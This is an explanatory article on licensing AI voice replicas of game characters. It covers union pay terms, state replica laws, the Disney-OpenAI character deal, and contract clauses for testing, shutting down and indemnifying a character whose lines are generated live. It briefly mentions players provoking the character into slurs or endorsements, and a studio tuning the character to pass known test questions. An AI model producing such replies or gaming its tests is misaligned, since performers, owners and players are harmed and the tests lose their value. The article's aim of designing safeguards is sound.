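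A voice must also be "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer's, a phrase that Davis+Gilbert point out the agreement doesn't define. If an actor plays a ghost, effects may alter his voice so much that listeners recognise the character but can't identify him. The agreement does include voices that people recognise in a role, which should help him. But the union complained in May that the employers' wording covered prompts that name a performer and not those that name a character. A studio that asks an AI tool for a character such as "Captain Brine" could get much the same voice as one that asks for the actor.

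### Paying for speech without a script

For ordinary replica dialogue, a performer earns one session fee for every 300 lines, with a line averaging ten words. Real-time generation has a flat minimum instead. GamesBeat reports it as 7.5 times scale, where scale is the union's minimum rate. At the line rate, that would pay for

7.5 × 300 = 2,250 lines

A popular character could speak that many in a few seconds. If ten million players each heard one new ten-word line, the line rate would come to

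10,000,000 / 300 ≈ 33,333 session fees

The comparison exaggerates what the performer has lost, because no studio would have paid an actor to record ten million lines. In a scripted game, a studio also pays for a line once, however many players hear it. But the comparison does show how little the fee depends on use, since Brine's actor could receive the same minimum whether Brine talks to a thousand people or a hundred million. In its comments on the May proposals, SAG-AFTRA put six times scale at about $6,000 or more, so the minimum of 7.5 times scale would be roughly $7,500 before later pay rises.

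Employers argued that real-time speech is hard to track and pay for by usage. That argument seems weak for a rented voice model, because the supplier usually has to measure the text or audio to send a bill. The better argument for a flat fee is that a studio can't predict how much players will talk, and paying for every line might make the feature unaffordable if it became popular.

SpiralAI promised royalties for Ryza. How much they are worth to her voice actress, Yuri Noguchi, depends on the percentage, how many others share the money, and whether SpiralAI subtracts its computing costs first.

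Suppose Brine's actor can choose between $7,500 and 1% of the income from Brine's conversations. The two are equal when

0.01 × income = $7,500, so income = $750,000

If Brine earns $5 million, the actor's share is worth $50,000. If the licensor withdraws Brine after a bad first week in which the character earned $100,000, the share is worth $1,000. The actor would then lose money because of words he never spoke, so a contract that pays a minimum plus a share would be fairer to him.

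Paying the performer a share has another drawback in an app like RyzaChat, where players can pay to keep chatting. She may earn more the longer players spend in intimate conversations, including ones she would have refused to record. She should be able to exclude some uses without giving up her share of the rest.

Paying the performer a share of income has the practical advantage of giving her a reason to inspect the accounts. Her agent needs figures on income, and probably on use, to check the percentage. A flat fee gives the studio no comparable reason to record those figures.

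### Replica laws and unscripted speech

Laws protect performers who have no union agreement, and some also protect people who have died. In the United States, these are mostly state laws, and they focus on whether a replica was authorized.

| Law or bill | Main rule | What it means for generated speech |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025 | Voids a term that lets a replica replace a performer's work if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had no suitable lawyer or union agreement | The description should mention live conversation; the law sets no limit on the words |
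| New York's 2024 law on replica contracts, in force since January 2025 | Applies a very similar test | As in California |
| California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025 | Requires consent from whoever holds a dead performer's rights before a replica appears in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording | Once the holder consents, the law doesn't govern what the replica says |
| New York's 2021 law on dead performers, amended in December 2025 | Protects performers who lived in New York when they died; the amendment strengthened the requirement for their heirs' consent | The 2021 wording dealt with replicas in "scripted" works, a poor fit for a character without a script |
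| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | Treats a person's voice as property, even when software simulates it | Useful against unauthorised copies; little help when an authorised replica says something vile |
| The federal NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | Would create a national right over replicas and limit most living adults' licences to ten years | Would require a description of uses but not approval of each line |

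AB 2602 voids a term only if all the conditions are met. If Brine's actor had no lawyer or union and signed a form letting the studio use his voice "for any purpose", the studio probably couldn't enforce that term for new replica performances. If a lawyer had negotiated the replica rights and the contract stated the terms clearly, the vague description alone would not void the term. A short description may also be enough. "Captain Brine's spoken replies to players, generated during play" describes the kind of work the replica will do, though it doesn't specify whether Brine will discuss diets.

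AB 1836 sets minimum damages of $10,000, which might deter a small studio from copying a dead star without permission. It would do little for an estate that agreed to the replica and then disliked a clip. Jones lived in New York when he died, so New York's law may matter more to his family than California's. New York's law originally referred to scripted works, which shows how rules written with films in mind can leave out a character whose lines are generated by a language model.

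Tennessee's ELVIS Act could help against copies built from extracted voice clips like Ryza's. It covers people who knowingly make a voice available to the public without authorisation, and people who supply tools whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised copies. The rule on tools would be harder to apply to a general voice model with many lawful uses.

SAG-AFTRA (2025) presented NO FAKES as a single national framework based on consent. The ten-year limit on licences would matter most to performers who negotiate their own contracts, because the bill exempts licences under a union agreement that already covers replicas. A union performer's consent to real-time speech could therefore last indefinitely.

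Frankfurt Kurnit expect employers that comply with the union agreement to be ahead on state laws too, which seems right for consent. But if players get Brine to recommend living on water for a week, the actor's voice has still been used with his permission, and none of these laws was written for complaints about what a voice is made to say. Older rules on false endorsement may help him if listeners think he personally recommended a product. For most of what Brine might say, the actor has to rely on his contract.

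### A character licence without voices

An owner can avoid part of this problem by licensing a character without its voice. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 animated, masked or non-human characters to OpenAI for three years so that users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, could make short clips with them. The agreement excluded "any talent likenesses or voices", according to OpenAI.

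*Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reported that Darth Vader was among the characters Disney licensed to OpenAI for Sora. He was easy to include because his costume shows no actor's face. Sora users would have been able to put Vader in a clip, but the licence gave them no right to James Earl Jones's voice. The talking Vader in Fortnite needed rights to both the character and the voice.

The deal's published limits also covered sex, drugs, alcohol and encounters with other companies' characters. Disney planned to stream a selection of the clips on Disney+, and its staff could have watched each clip before choosing it, but they could not screen Vader's replies in Fortnite this way.

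The arrangement is now over. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to close Sora and that it and Disney were ending their partnership. Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026) noted that this came only three months after the companies announced the deal. Sora's closure is enough to explain why the partnership ended, so the ending isn't evidence that users had broken the limits or that Disney had found them too weak.

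### What a contract can control when nobody has seen the words

The owner can't approve generated lines in advance, so the parties can only agree on the conditions under which the character speaks and what happens after a bad reply.

The choice of verb in a contract can decide whether a single slip by the character is a breach. If a studio promises that Brine "will not discuss politics", it breaks the contract the first time a player gets him to name a party. If it promises to forbid the subject in his prompt, filter for it and test the result, it can keep its word even though Brine sometimes slips. An owner will prefer the stricter promise because the owner then doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A studio that accepts it should at least agree in advance what happens after a breach, since with enough players one is almost certain.

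For Brine, a workable clause might read:

> The studio will run the agreed hostile tests on each new version of Captain Brine before release. The studio may block a word or subject immediately without approval, but must tell the owner within a day. If the owner or the performer reports a slur, sexual talk or encouragement of self-harm, the studio will stop generated speech within one hour. Brine will then use only approved recorded lines until the studio has fixed the fault and repeated the tests.

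*Approved topics* belong in a schedule to the contract, together with the persona prompt and the character's approved ways of changing the subject. The owner can then review and object to changes to the prompt, which is much easier than reviewing millions of replies. But requiring approval can delay fixes. If Epic had needed a week of review for each change to Vader, it could not have fixed the character on its first morning. The clause above therefore lets the studio block a subject first and tell the owner afterwards.

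*Barred uses*, such as the ban on endorsements in Epic's Star Wars rules, work best when they restrict the studio's own decisions, because the studio can then comply fully whatever players do. Players may persuade Brine to praise a soft drink, but only the studio or its partners can decide to put that recording in an advertisement. A performer can also forbid the studio to train other voices on his recordings or to use his replica for a second character.

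For *approval of tests*, the contract should specify more than a pass mark, because scores vary with the judge. It should name the judge, the test questions, the number of attempts, and the versions of the model and filters, and require another test when any of these changes. The owner might keep some questions secret, because a studio that knows every question can prepare Brine for the test without making him any better at handling players.

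The performer should be able to hear some of the test audio, because a transcript won't show that the replica made a threat sound affectionate. The performer or the family may also care about things the owner doesn't, such as whether the voice sounds drunk or ill.

*Shutdown rights* depend mainly on how quickly the studio acts. In the earlier example of a trick that spreads through a clip, Brine gave 25,000 bad replies a day, or about 1,040 an hour. Players hear about 520 of them if the studio silences him within 30 minutes, but about 62,500 if the owner sends its complaint on a Friday evening and nobody reads it for 60 hours. An owner therefore needs a telephone number that somebody answers at night more than a strongly worded right to terminate.

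Someone could abuse such a right. An owner, for example, could threaten to silence Brine while negotiating a higher fee. The studio can limit that risk by listing the kinds of reply that trigger a shutdown and requiring either a recording of the reply or a successful reproduction. A reproduction is safer evidence than a recording, but Brine may not repeat the same reply on request. The contract should specify how many attempts are enough and whether he stays silent while the studio makes them.

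*Indemnities* are promises to cover another party's losses. Brine's owner will want the studio to pay if a toy company cancels a deal over a clip. The studio will want the model's supplier to pay if the model failed to follow a clear instruction, and the supplier may blame the studio's prompt. The companies may never agree on which component failed. The contract should therefore specify who pays while the cause is unknown, and whether it matters that a player provoked the reply.

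The amount an indemnity covers matters as much as its wording. If the lost toy deal was worth $2 million and the studio's liability is capped at $500,000, the owner bears the other $1.5 million. A small studio may not be able to pay even the $500,000. An indemnity also doesn't repair a reputation, and an actor may struggle to prove how much money he lost because strangers heard his voice use a slur.

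One solution is to agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach. The union agreement already does this for late payment, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. Under Brine's contract, the studio could owe a fixed sum for each hour that he keeps talking after a valid shutdown notice. Those hours would be easier to prove than the cost of a bad reply, and the studio controls them. A fixed sum for every slur would be less sensible, because the total would depend on pranksters and the studio would have a reason not to look for slurs.

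All these clauses require evidence. A right to inspect records is of little use if the studio does not store conversations, as with Vader. The parties could agree on other records, such as counts of blocked replies, player reports, and the results of repeated tests. The owner could also send its own testers into the public game to hear the same character that players hear, without anyone storing a child's conversation.

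### When the agreement ends

A licence's end date is simple to apply to recorded dialogue because existing lines are clearly separate from new ones. During the union talks, employers proposed a three-year licence for unlimited replica dialogue. A studio that didn't renew could keep using the lines it had already made but couldn't generate new ones. SAG-AFTRA rejected the proposal because it objected to unlimited buyouts.

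That division doesn't help with live speech, which the proposal left out. A character who generates each reply has no stock of finished lines, so he falls silent when generation stops. If players have paid for Brine, the studio may need the right to keep a set of approved recordings in the game after the licence for live speech ends.

The material the studio has to delete may include the voice model, the actor's recordings, a separate adapter trained on Brine's dialogue, backups, and test conversations. Suppliers may hold copies too. The contract should list these items and require each company to confirm that it has deleted them. It should also forbid anyone to train a general model on Brine's dialogue.

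Bankruptcy can transfer a replica to a company the performer never dealt with. In guidance on its contract for independent games, SAG-AFTRA says that a buyer takes on the obligations attached to the replica and must obtain the performer's consent for any future use. An actor without a union contract should ask for the same terms, and for the right to have the voice model deleted if the studio closes.
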